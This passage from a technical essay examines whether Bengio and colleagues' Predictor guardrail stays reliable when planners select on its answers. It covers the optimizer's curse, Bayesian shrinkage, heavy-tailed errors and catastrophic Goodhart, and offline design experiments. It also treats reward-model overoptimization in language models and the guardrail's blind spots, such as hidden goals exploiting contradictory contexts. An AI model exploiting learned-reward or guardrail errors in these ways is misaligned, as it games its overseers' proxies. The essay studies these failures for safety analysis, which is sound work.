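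The formal paper doesn't exclude planners, but it is unclear how the assumption applies to them. The wedding couple ask about all 92 days whatever the answers are, so the distribution of their questions is fixed. However, they rely on only one answer, and its error may be far larger than average. The average error can therefore be small over the questions people ask but much larger over the answers they use.

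A program that improves a plan step by step also changes its questions in response to earlier answers. The formal paper's model of the world allows for this, because Bengio and colleagues assume that released predictions can influence later events, and a user's next question is such an event. But if λ_n includes such users, it should change whenever the network does.

### What the 2025 paper concedes about finite training

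In practice, the search for good theories can miss some. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare it to the task of a visually impaired person who must find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each location is a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. The searcher can guess from familiar terrain where other mountains might be, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every location. Bengio and colleagues propose including every theory that human scientists have already put forward. This prevents the system from overlooking a known theory, though it could still miss a better one that nobody has thought of.

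A missed theory causes the kind of uneven error that an average hides. In the earlier example, two theories of Montreal's climate have posterior weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They give a 4% and a 9% chance of rain on New Year's Day, so if training never finds the second theory, the network answers 0.04 instead of 0.05, an error hardly anyone would notice. But if the theories give a 1% and a 91% chance that a certain riverside field will flood next spring, the network answers 0.01, while the posterior answer is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.19.

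The network makes errors only on questions where the missing theory disagrees with the other one. A builder who picks the safest-looking site from a long list could easily choose that field. The training loss may not reveal the problem, because if training compares theories only with others the system has already proposed, every comparison can be correct while a good theory is missing.

Training can also find a theory but get its details slightly wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider this easier to handle because there are methods for estimating how large a network's errors are. They call this "computational uncertainty" because more computation can reduce it without new data. A guardrail could allow for it with a stricter threshold. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network with finite resources "cannot compute the most accurate answer for every possible query". To counter attacks, they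 suggest using extra computation at run time to correct the estimate where an attacker is exploiting it.

Some queries have no correct answer. A conditional probability is a ratio, P_n(x and y)/P_n(x), and if the context x is impossible, the ratio is 0/0. Any answer then satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues think a hidden goal could influence the output through this loophole, so they would have the guardrail reject contradictory contexts. They would also have it reject extremely improbable ones, partly because the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

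Dividing a joint probability by a very small context probability magnifies errors. Suppose a context has a probability of one in a million and y is true in a tenth of those cases. The joint probability is 10^-7 and the correct answer is 0.1. A program that overestimates the joint probability by 5 × 10^-7 will output 0.6. A network that outputs conditional probabilities directly avoids the division, but it may have had very little training on contexts this unusual. Users can reach such contexts without any search, by adding one odd condition after another.

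### The gap that computation cannot close

An answer's error is at most the approximation gap plus the posterior's error, and more computing power reduces only the approximation gap.

Bengio and colleagues write that their framework turns the problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem. There is much truth in this. An ordinary image classifier learns from labelled photographs, and extra computing power can't supply the label for a photograph unlike any in the collection. The posterior, by contrast, has a definite value even on queries nobody has asked, because the prior and the dataset determine it. Developers can keep generating new training queries for as long as they can pay for the computing time. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues therefore describes scaling as "only limited by computation, not by data".

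However, training can cover only a tiny share of the possible queries. Developers can now produce as many examples as their budget allows, but the answers to the remaining queries still depend on how well the network generalizes. The mismatch between π and λ also remains. At zero loss it doesn't matter which queries users ask, but at any positive loss the density ratio matters as much as it did before.

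The posterior's own error also remains. The formal paper measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, including in its main safety result, Theorem 5.26. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether a finite dataset contains enough information for the posterior to recognize the relevant hazards. LawZero also says in its press release that the safety case doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

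If all the weather records came from an unusually dry decade, even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly could forecast too little rain for every day of the summer. Whether the wedding couple add to that error by choosing the day with the lowest forecast depends on the prior.

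## The optimizer's curse and when Bayesian reasoning removes it

Suppose the forecasts for the couple's 92 summer days contain errors that average zero on every date. A traveller whose ticket falls on one of those dates has no reason to expect more rain than forecast. The couple do, because booking the day with the lowest forecast favours days whose forecasts are too low, even though the couple never look for errors.

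The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which they wrote for decision analysts. Clients of these analysts often doubt that a recommended investment will do as well as promised, and Smith and Winkler argued that this doubt may be justified.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

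Let v_1, …, v_n be the true values of n options, and let V_1, …, V_n be unbiased estimates, so that each V_i would average v_i if analysts repeated their work many times. The planner picks option i*, which has the highest estimate. Let b be the option that is truly best. Then

V_i* − v_i* ≥ V_i* − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b.

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than V_i*. Because b depends only on the true values, the error on the right averages zero. The left side is the planner's disappointment, which therefore averages at least zero. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof. The average is strictly positive whenever the errors have some chance of putting another option ahead of b.

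In Smith and Winkler's main example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a planner who picks that option overestimates its value by an average of 0.85. The table extends their calculation, which stopped at ten options.

| Options, all worth zero | Expected disappointment |
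|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Equal true values are the worst case, because even a small error can then decide the ranking. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were a distance Δ apart. With Δ = 1, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. With Δ = 3, the expected disappointment drops to 0.07. These figures come from a 2007 correction, published after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. The original paper gave the expected disappointment at Δ = 1 as 0.22.

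Errors that all options share do less harm. If the Predictor overstates the chance of rain by the same amount on every summer day, the couple still book the same day. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate overstates by half a unit on average. If the errors always agree, the average overstatement is zero, and if they always disagree, it is a full unit. A network's errors on similar questions are probably positively correlated, which should weaken the curse.

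The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the planner isn't necessarily making a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best choice. The harm comes from taking that estimate at face value, for instance if the couple turn down an indoor hall because their chosen day looks almost certain to be dry.

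The winner's curse is a closely related effect in auctions, where each bidder has a separate estimate of what the item is worth and the most optimistic bidder tends to win. In classroom auctions described in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. A bidder can allow for this by considering what winning would imply about rivals' estimates, whereas a planner has no rivals and sees every estimate. Many statisticians use "winner's curse" for both effects.

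### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose treating the estimates as noisy data and combining them with a prior. Suppose the true values of 1,000 options are draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and each estimate adds independent normal noise, also with variance one. The estimates then have variance two and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because true value and noise have equal variance, each contributes half of that on average. The chosen option is therefore worth about 2.3 on average, and a planner who takes its estimate at face value overestimates it by about 2.3.

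Bayes' rule gives the correction. If the prior mean is μ₀, the true values have variance ν² and the noise has variance τ², the posterior mean for an option with estimate V is

(τ²μ₀ + ν²V)/(τ² + ν²).

Here that equals V/2. A planner who halves all 1,000 estimates expects 2.3 and gets 2.3 on average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate toward the prior mean. The planner still picks the same option, since halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged. The truly best option would have been worth 3.24 on average, so the noise still leads to a worse choice, but the planner no longer expects too much from it.

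When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which option is chosen. With the same prior, an estimate of 2 with noise variance 0.25 shrinks to 1.6, while an estimate of 3 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 0.6. A planner who compared the raw estimates would pick the second option, even though its expected value after shrinkage is lower.

The optimizer's curse does not recur when the adjusted estimates are exact posterior means, though it can after most other adjustments. In the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends this remedy, one reader objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, so the planner may face the same problem again.

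### Why selection does not bias an exact posterior

Let D be all the data, and let m_i(D) = E[v_i | D] be the posterior mean of option i. The planner picks an option i* by any rule that depends only on D, with coin flips allowed for ties. Once D is known, i* is simply one of the options, so

E[v_i* | D] = m_i*(D).

Averaging over all possible datasets gives E[v_i* − m_i*(D)] = 0, so the expected disappointment is zero for any number of options and any such rule. The proof doesn't require normal distributions, equal noise or independent errors.

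It also covers probabilities. Let v_i be 1 if day i stays dry and 0 if it rains, so that m_i is the posterior probability that day i stays dry. Even if the couple searches a million dates, they should still believe the winning date has a 97% chance of staying dry if that is its exact posterior probability.

The original estimates were unbiased in the sense that, for fixed true values, they equal those values on average over the noise. A posterior mean instead averages over the true values that remain plausible given the data. The planner knows the data but not the true values, so only the posterior mean's property helps.

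The statistician Philip Dawid made the general point in 1994 that the posterior of any quantity "is the same, whether it was chosen in advance or selected" after seeing the data (quoted in Lu and Deng, 2016, *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*).

D must contain all the data used for the selection. Lu and Deng revisit an example in which ten treatments have true effects with variance one, half of it common to all ten, and are measured with noise variance four. The highest measurement is typically about 3.25. Given that measurement alone, the posterior mean of the treatment's effect is 3.25/5 = 0.65, but it falls to 0.40 given that the measurement was also the highest of ten. The other nine measurements contain information about the common part of the effect, and a reasoner who uses all ten needs no further correction. The Predictor's target meets this requirement because the posterior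 P_n uses the whole dataset for every query.

The man with the rainfall records fails it because he chooses dates using notebooks that the posterior was not conditioned on. He could therefore make money from an insurer even if it set its prices from the exact posterior. Immunity to selection protects people who choose using the Predictor's answers, but not a company whose customers have information the Predictor lacks.

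Selection can also happen before the data arrive. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a case in which analysts estimate a success rate only from experiments with at least two successes. If the rate is the same in every experiment, ignoring this filter biases the posterior. A dataset of published drug trials could have the same problem, and the Predictor would then overrate new drugs even if a user asked about only one drug.

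### A wrong prior brings the curse back

The expected disappointment is zero only on average over worlds drawn from the prior. Suppose the planner in the earlier example still assumes that true values have variance one, but their actual variance is 0.25. The highest of 1,000 estimates is about 3.6. The planner halves it and expects 1.8, but the right factor is one fifth, so the option is worth only 0.7. If the true values had variance four, the planner would expect 3.6 and get 5.8. A planner with a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, doesn't shrink the estimates, so the optimizer's curse remains in full.

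Dawid accepted that Bayesian answers can look unreasonable under selection, but according to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) he blamed badly specified priors, not Bayesian updating. This is logically right but of limited help to someone who has to choose the prior. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian solution by asking where the planner is supposed to get the distributions.

Companies that run many similar experiments can reasonably estimate the prior from their data. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) do this for online experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They warn that Bayesian analysis is arguably most sensitive to the prior when selection is involved, so they adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In a later version, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that their method is less biased than existing ones even when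 the model's assumptions are badly wrong.

The Predictor's prior is harder to check because it assigns weights to theories of the whole world, and there is no record of past worlds to compare it with. In the example of the couple's dry decade, if the prior gives unusual decades their proper weight, the exact posterior already accounts for the chance that the records are misleading, so choosing the driest-looking day adds no further error on average. But if the prior treats ten years of records as more representative than they are, each day's forecast stays too close to that day's record, and the couple will tend to book a day that was dry for those ten years only by luck.

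### What approximation does to the argument

A planner who uses a trained network sees only the sum m_i + a_i, where m_i is the posterior mean for option i and a_i is the network's approximation error on that option. The planner picks the option with the highest sum, but the proof covers only m_i.

How much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 plans have exact posterior means with a standard deviation of one, and two hypothetical networks score them. The first network makes a normally distributed error on every plan, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average size of 0.08. Its highest score is too high by only about 0.03 on average, because the ranking depends mostly on real differences between the plans. The second network is exact on 99.8% of plans, five units too high on 0.1%, and five units too low on the other 0.1%. Its errors have an average size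 of 0.01, one-eighth of the first network's. But a list of 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated plan, which usually gets the highest score. That score is therefore too high by about three units on average, roughly a hundred times as much as with the first network.

Calibration partly removes the curse. A network is calibrated if, among queries drawn from the training-query distribution π that receive a score s, the exact posterior means average s. If the planner draws options from π and keeps the one that a calibrated network scores highest, the earlier proof works with the network's scores in place of D, and the expected disappointment is zero. Training with a squared-error loss pushes the network toward calibration, because the loss falls when the network replaces a score with the average correct answer for the queries that receive it. The second network above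 is badly calibrated at high scores. Most plans that it scores at five are ordinary plans with a large error, and full calibration would lower those scores.

However, training may not fix errors in the top scores, because few training queries receive those scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that keep the highest-scoring of N random candidates. With N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. The paper proves that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. A small search is therefore unlikely to reveal a fault in the top millionth of scores.

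Calibration over π also doesn't help a planner who moves away from π. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two measured the gain with a predictive model instead of observed outcomes. The usual defences were that the model was accurate and calibrated on held-out data, or that a second model, trained on separate data, had evaluated the choices. Bastani and colleagues prove that the curse can be arbitrarily large even when all these defences hold.

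One cause is regularization, which keeps a model from overfitting by pulling its estimates toward zero where data are scarce. This bias can be small on past decisions but large on the ones a planner prefers. A second model trained in the same way has the same bias, so comparing the two won't reveal it. Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, which they designed so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still reported employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real refugee programmes, obtained by similar methods, range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are zero, and one of the research groups has since produced estimates that don't depend on a model.

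A planner could in principle shrink the network's scores to allow for a_i, as Smith and Winkler shrink noisy estimates. This would require the distribution of a_i among the options that the planner's search reaches, but the training error measures only the average size of a_i over π.

### Light and heavy tails

Under very strong selection, the outcome depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write an option's score as U = V + X, where V is now the true value and X is the error. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

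Suppose the value V and the error X are independent and normal, each with mean zero and variance one. A score of 10 is about e^25 times more likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 than from a value of 10 and no error. Options that score above 10 are worth about 5 on average, and those that score above 100 about 50. Half of the score is error, but selecting more strongly still yields better options.

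Suppose the errors are instead heavy-tailed and exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x)³. Their standard deviation is 0.87, slightly smaller than before. The chance of an error above 10 is one in 1,331, while the chance of a true value above 10 is less than one in 10^23, so nearly every option that scores above 10 is an ordinary option with a huge error. Options that score above 10 are worth about 0.3 on average, and those that score above 100 about 0.03, so a planner who insists on an extremely high score does hardly better than one who picks at random.

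Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general. If true values have no upper bound and the error is independent of the value, with a tail lighter than any exponential, the expected value grows without limit as the required score rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the expected value returns to that of a random option. They call the second outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which Marilyn Strathern stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's law is broader than the optimizer's curse, since it also covers people who change their behaviour to raise the measure. The curse means only that the planner gets less than the estimate, which can happen even when the choice is excellent.

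Limiting how far the planner moves from π may not prevent the catastrophic outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when scores are heavy-tailed, a planner can reach any average score while keeping the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio, as close to zero as desired. The planner does this by picking an enormous score very rarely, which raises the average but adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains a finite bound by instead limiting Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large density ratios.

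Zhang and colleagues also describe how fast the largest of n errors can grow as n increases. If the chance of an error above x falls like exp(−x^θ), the expected maximum grows like (log n)^(1/θ). For normal errors, θ = 2, and going from a thousand options to a million raises this expression from 2.6 to 3.7. With θ = 1/2, it rises from 48 to 191.

The result on KL divergence holds whether or not errors are independent of true values. But Kwa and colleagues' two results about what high-scoring options are worth assume independence, which they concede is probably false in practice. In their counterexample, the true value V is normal with variance one. The error is normal with variance four when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every value of V, but high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so the expected value of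 V stops growing as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0. Working out the integral gives 1, the top of the noisy range, which still means that the expected value stops growing.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines cases where value and error are dependent. It finds that when the two are jointly normal and value varies more than error, stronger selection keeps yielding better options, whatever the correlation. It also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur with low values. Selecting for high scores then drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail thickness alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

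Even normal errors can eventually ruin a search if bad options have noisier scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers with mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with a lower mean μ_w and a larger standard deviation σ_w. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

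With means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 3,000 candidates. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.6, it happens at about 260.

The Predictor's approximation gap can't exceed 1, so errors in its probabilities can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. But a planner usually multiplies probabilities by payoffs, so if the payoffs vary enormously, the errors in expected value will too. For example, an overestimate of 0.001 on a plan that might earn $10 billion adds $10 million to its expected value. Bounded errors can also determine the choice between plans with similar chances of success. If every plan really has a 10% to 20% chance but the network puts one at 90%, the planner will choose that one.

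Moderate searches may not reveal which kind of tail a network's errors have. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of open reward models looked light-tailed, though they could check only a tiny part of the possible inputs. In simulations with bounded true values, Gui and colleagues found that a planner's results kept improving as it searched more candidates when errors were normal, but rose and then fell when errors were clearly heavy-tailed. With one heavy-tailed distribution whose tails were only slightly thicker than a normal distribution's, results were still improving at 512 candidates, the largest search they ran, although their theorem implies that results must eventually fall to the level of a random choice.

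## Experiments in which optimizers exploit learned models

In offline model-based optimization, engineers fit a network to past measurements of molecules, materials or robots, then search for the design with the highest predicted score. "Offline" means that nobody measures anything new until the search is over, so the network's mistakes go uncorrected during the search.

### Designing against a fitted network

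Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the plain method, which they wanted to replace with one that trains the network to give low scores to designs far from its data. In the plain method, developers train a network f to predict scores by minimizing its average squared error on the dataset. A program then takes a known design x and repeats the step

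x ← x + η · ∇f(x),

where ∇f(x) is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest and η sets the step size. In a typical search, Kolli (2023), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, took 200 such steps from each of 128 starting designs, or 25,600 steps in all. The program can see everything inside the network but none of the true scores of its new designs. Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, warn that it easily finds adversarial examples, inputs on which the network is badly wrong, even though the engineer only wants a good design.

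To test such methods, researchers need the true scores. One task is to find an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a particular protein. Biologists have measured all 65,536 possible sequences, so a lookup table gives the true score of any proposal. The network trains only on the lower-scoring half. For robot designs, a physics simulator supplies the true score. For superconductors, researchers use a second trained model in place of the true score, which makes that task less convincing.

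Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024, *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*) tried plain gradient ascent on eight tasks, with 2,048 queries to the network per search. The table gives average true scores over ten runs. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own units.

| Task | Best design in the data | Design ranked first by the search | Best of the top 128 |
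|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, a test function of two variables | −13.0 | −245.1 | −115.3 |
| Oil-soluble molecule | 11.3 | −5.4 | −5.1 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.429 | 0.977 |
| Fluorescent protein | 3.53 | 3.18 | 3.49 |
| DNA that raises gene expression | 7.12 | 6.82 | 7.38 |
| Molecule with a chosen effect on blood | 0.61 | −1.95 | −1.95 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Dose of the drug warfarin | −0.19 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

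On seven of the eight tasks, the first-ranked design was worse than the best design already in the data. Testing 128 designs helped a great deal on the DNA tasks, but plain gradient ascent still failed to match the best existing design on five tasks. The worst result came from a function of only two variables, so the problem isn't confined to designs with hundreds of parts.

In the molecule task, the true score rewards molecules that dissolve in oil and penalizes rings of atoms. Yao and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimization, which fits a simpler model to the network's predictions to decide where to search next. The molecule it ranked first had an average true score of −52.5, far below the 11.3 already in the data. But the best of its top 128 averaged 135.3, higher than any other method achieved. The search had found molecules with both very high and very low true scores, and the predicted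 scores didn't reliably separate them.

One of the molecules it proposed had two rings. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the data have two or more, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the network saw too few to learn about them. The network's root-mean-square error was 4.6 over the whole dataset but 25.5 on molecules with at least two rings, so these 2.7% of molecules account for more than 80% of the total squared error. A planner that chooses only molecules with at least two rings has a density ratio of about 1/0.027 = 37. With an overall error of 4.6, the error on the chosen molecules can be at most 4.6 × √37 = 28, so the actual error of 25.5 is close to the worst case.

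Plain gradient ascent did better in other experiments. In tests by Trabucco and colleagues, the best of 128 designs it produced beat the training data on five of seven tasks. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it scored only 0.293, while the data already contained a design scoring 0.565. Yet Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, got excellent Ant designs by optimizing against a single ordinary network. Even their median design scored 318, compared with 108.5 for the best in the data. Small differences in the network or the search probably explain the contrast, and that sensitivity is worrying for anyone who can't check the result. *Design-Bench* (2022), which introduced the set of tasks most of these papers use, also notes the "comparatively high efficacy" of simple methods.

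The benefit of optimizing against a learned model depends heavily on how many designs the engineer can test. On the superconductor task, the best of 128 designs from Fu and Levine's plain network scored 89.6, compared with 73.9 for the best material in the data, but the median design scored only 54.1. Testing all 128 would have found an improvement, but a single design chosen at random would probably have been worse than the best material already known.

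### Where offline design stands now

Methods have improved since then. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods published from 2024 onwards on five tasks. When allowed 128 tests, every method beat the best training design on every task. Scores run from 0 for the worst design in the full dataset to 1 for the best, with the best designs hidden during training. The highest average score was 0.988 for eight-letter DNA sequences, 0.686 for ten-letter ones and 0.514 for superconductors. Each score counts only the best of 128 attempts, so these results don't show how far off the predictions were.

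*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) still describes networks that predict erratically away from their data and mislead the search. Its method penalizes networks whose predictions change sharply when their parameters change slightly, and it improved results by up to 9.6%. According to *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026), plain gradient ascent on a single network is still the most common way to search, and it can exploit regions where the network overestimates.

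Lyu and colleagues argue that developers should minimize errors in ranking rather than errors in scores, because a planner only compares designs. They trained networks on the lowest-scoring 60% of points from the Branin function. The network trained to minimize squared error predicted too flat a surface and missed high-scoring regions, while the one trained to rank good designs above bad ones recovered all three peaks. However, every method's ranking error was larger for designs farther from the data. Lyu and colleagues conclude that in some cases no offline method can avoid overoptimism. Their experiment supports this, but their theorem gives only an upper limit on the ranking error, so it can't prove that the error must be large.

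These failures combine the two errors that matter for the Predictor. A network trained on molecules with few rings lacks data about rings, and its predictions also don't properly account for that lack. The experiments show what happens when a planner relies on a network trained only to be accurate on average. They don't show that a planner would exploit an exact posterior with the right prior, which would escape the optimizer's curse even with the same data. Extra training queries could narrow the Predictor's approximation gap, but they won't reveal how untested molecules behave.

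### When the true reward rises and then falls

Developers of language models similarly show people pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that as they optimized summaries more strongly against a reward model, human judges liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising.

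Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every level of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with six billion parameters, called the gold model, as the ground truth. They used it to label about 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with three million to three billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured the gold score as optimization proceeded.

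They used two kinds of optimizer. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so it sees only scores. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, and wrote d for its square root. With gold scores measured from the starting point, the results fitted these formulas well:

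best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive, depend on the proxy model, and have separate values for each method. The gold score first rises with the proxy score, then levels off and falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice as far in d and four times as far in KL divergence. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. It reaches zero at a KL divergence of 25, or roughly 200 billion responses. Best-of-n is thus a fairly safe way to search in practice, because moving further from the original model takes so many more samples, a limit that reinforcement learning lacks.

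Proxy models gave higher gold scores when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize noticeably more. A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed reinforcement learning, but in these experiments it gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence than stopping early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that quality also rises and then falls in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported that scoring each response cautiously with several reward models nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-n. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found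 that the models in its ensembles sometimes shared the same errors, which the optimizer could still exploit. The networks in an ensemble can also agree where they have no data. Fu and Levine trained 32 networks on points from a sine curve and found that they all made confident but wrong predictions away from those points.

A user who asks the Predictor to rate thousands of plans and picks the best-rated one is doing best-of-n, so the same decline could occur there. But the coefficients describe particular reward models trained on a limited number of noisy or synthetic comparisons, so nobody can use them to calculate where a Predictor's ratings would fail. The main experiments also used another neural network as the ground truth, and its quirks may have made it easier or harder to imitate than human judgment.

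### Low error with high regret

The experiments leave open whether better training would prevent these failures. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied this question for an agent that takes actions in a series of situations and receives a reward for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret is how far it falls short of the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1.

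Suppose developers train a learned reward on a distribution D of situations and actions, and its error is measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards. If some policy has regret of at least L, and D gives a total weight of less than ε to everything this policy does, then some learned reward has an expected error below ε on D but makes this policy optimal.

The proof constructs a reward function that matches the true reward everywhere except along the bad policy's path, where it assigns the maximum reward. No error is larger than the full range, and the errors occur only on a set with weight below ε, so the expected error is below ε. Under this function, the bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can beat it.

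Such policies are easy to find when there are many ways to fail. Suppose ε is 0.001 and there are more than a thousand bad policies whose paths never overlap. The weights that any training distribution puts on these paths can't add up to more than 1, so at least one path has a weight below 0.001, even if developers design the distribution to cover failures. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches can persist when developers penalize policies for departing from a reference policy, as they commonly do when training language models. If the reference model rarely gives a certain kind of terrible answer, comparisons drawn from it contain little evidence about such answers.

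The theorem shows that low expected error alone doesn't rule out this reward function. But training won't necessarily find it, and a network that generalizes sensibly may never give an untested path the highest score.

The mismatch disappears if D covers everything and the error is small enough. With a single decision, this follows from the earlier bound on individual queries. Let b be the best plan, x the plan with the highest predicted value, and m the smallest weight that D gives to any plan. The prediction for x is at least as high as the one for b, so the true shortfall is at most the sum of the errors on the two plans:

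v(b) − v(x) ≤ e(b) + e(x) ≤ ε/m.

Regret therefore stays below L whenever ε is below L · m, if values are scaled between 0 and 1. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences of decisions, with extra constants. As with individual queries, the required error becomes impractically small when there are very many plans.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a stronger negative result by Balkanski and Singer, who constructed a family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Convex functions are easy to minimize when a program can evaluate them anywhere. A reasonable number of random samples is enough to predict these functions' values accurately on average, but no algorithm that sees only those samples can reliably find a point whose value is closer than about 0.5 to the minimum. The samples contain almost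 no information about the feature that determines where the minimum lies, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

Qian and colleagues then prove that for several standard searches it is enough for the learned function to be accurate at every point the search visits, a requirement between average accuracy and accuracy everywhere. One of their examples is greedy selection, such as placing sensors one at a time, each where it adds the most coverage. If the true benefit of a sensor shrinks as others are added, greedy selection of ten sensors guarantees at least 65% of the best possible coverage when every value is exact. By their formula, the guarantee falls to 59% when the values the search checks are within 1% of the truth, and to 30% when they are within 10%.

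Accuracy along the path the search takes is a more realistic target for the Predictor than accuracy on all possible queries. It is still difficult to verify, because the path depends on the trained network, and a small change in an early answer can redirect the search. Even after training, developers would need true values along the path to check the Predictor's answers.

### Errors close to almost every point

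Errors are easier for an adversary to find if they lie close to ordinary questions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Spheres* that in high dimensions errors can be this close because of geometry alone, however rare they are. In their task, a network had to tell which of two spheres with the same centre a point was on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The spheres have 500 dimensions, so each point is a list of 500 numbers. Measuring the distance to the centre would always give the right answer.

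The researchers trained a network on 50 million random points, then tested it on ten million more from each sphere, and it made no mistakes. An error rate above about three in ten million on either sphere would very probably have produced at least one. They then moved points along the sphere's surface in the direction given by the network's gradient and found mistakes near ordinary points. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistake was about 0.18 away on average, while two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

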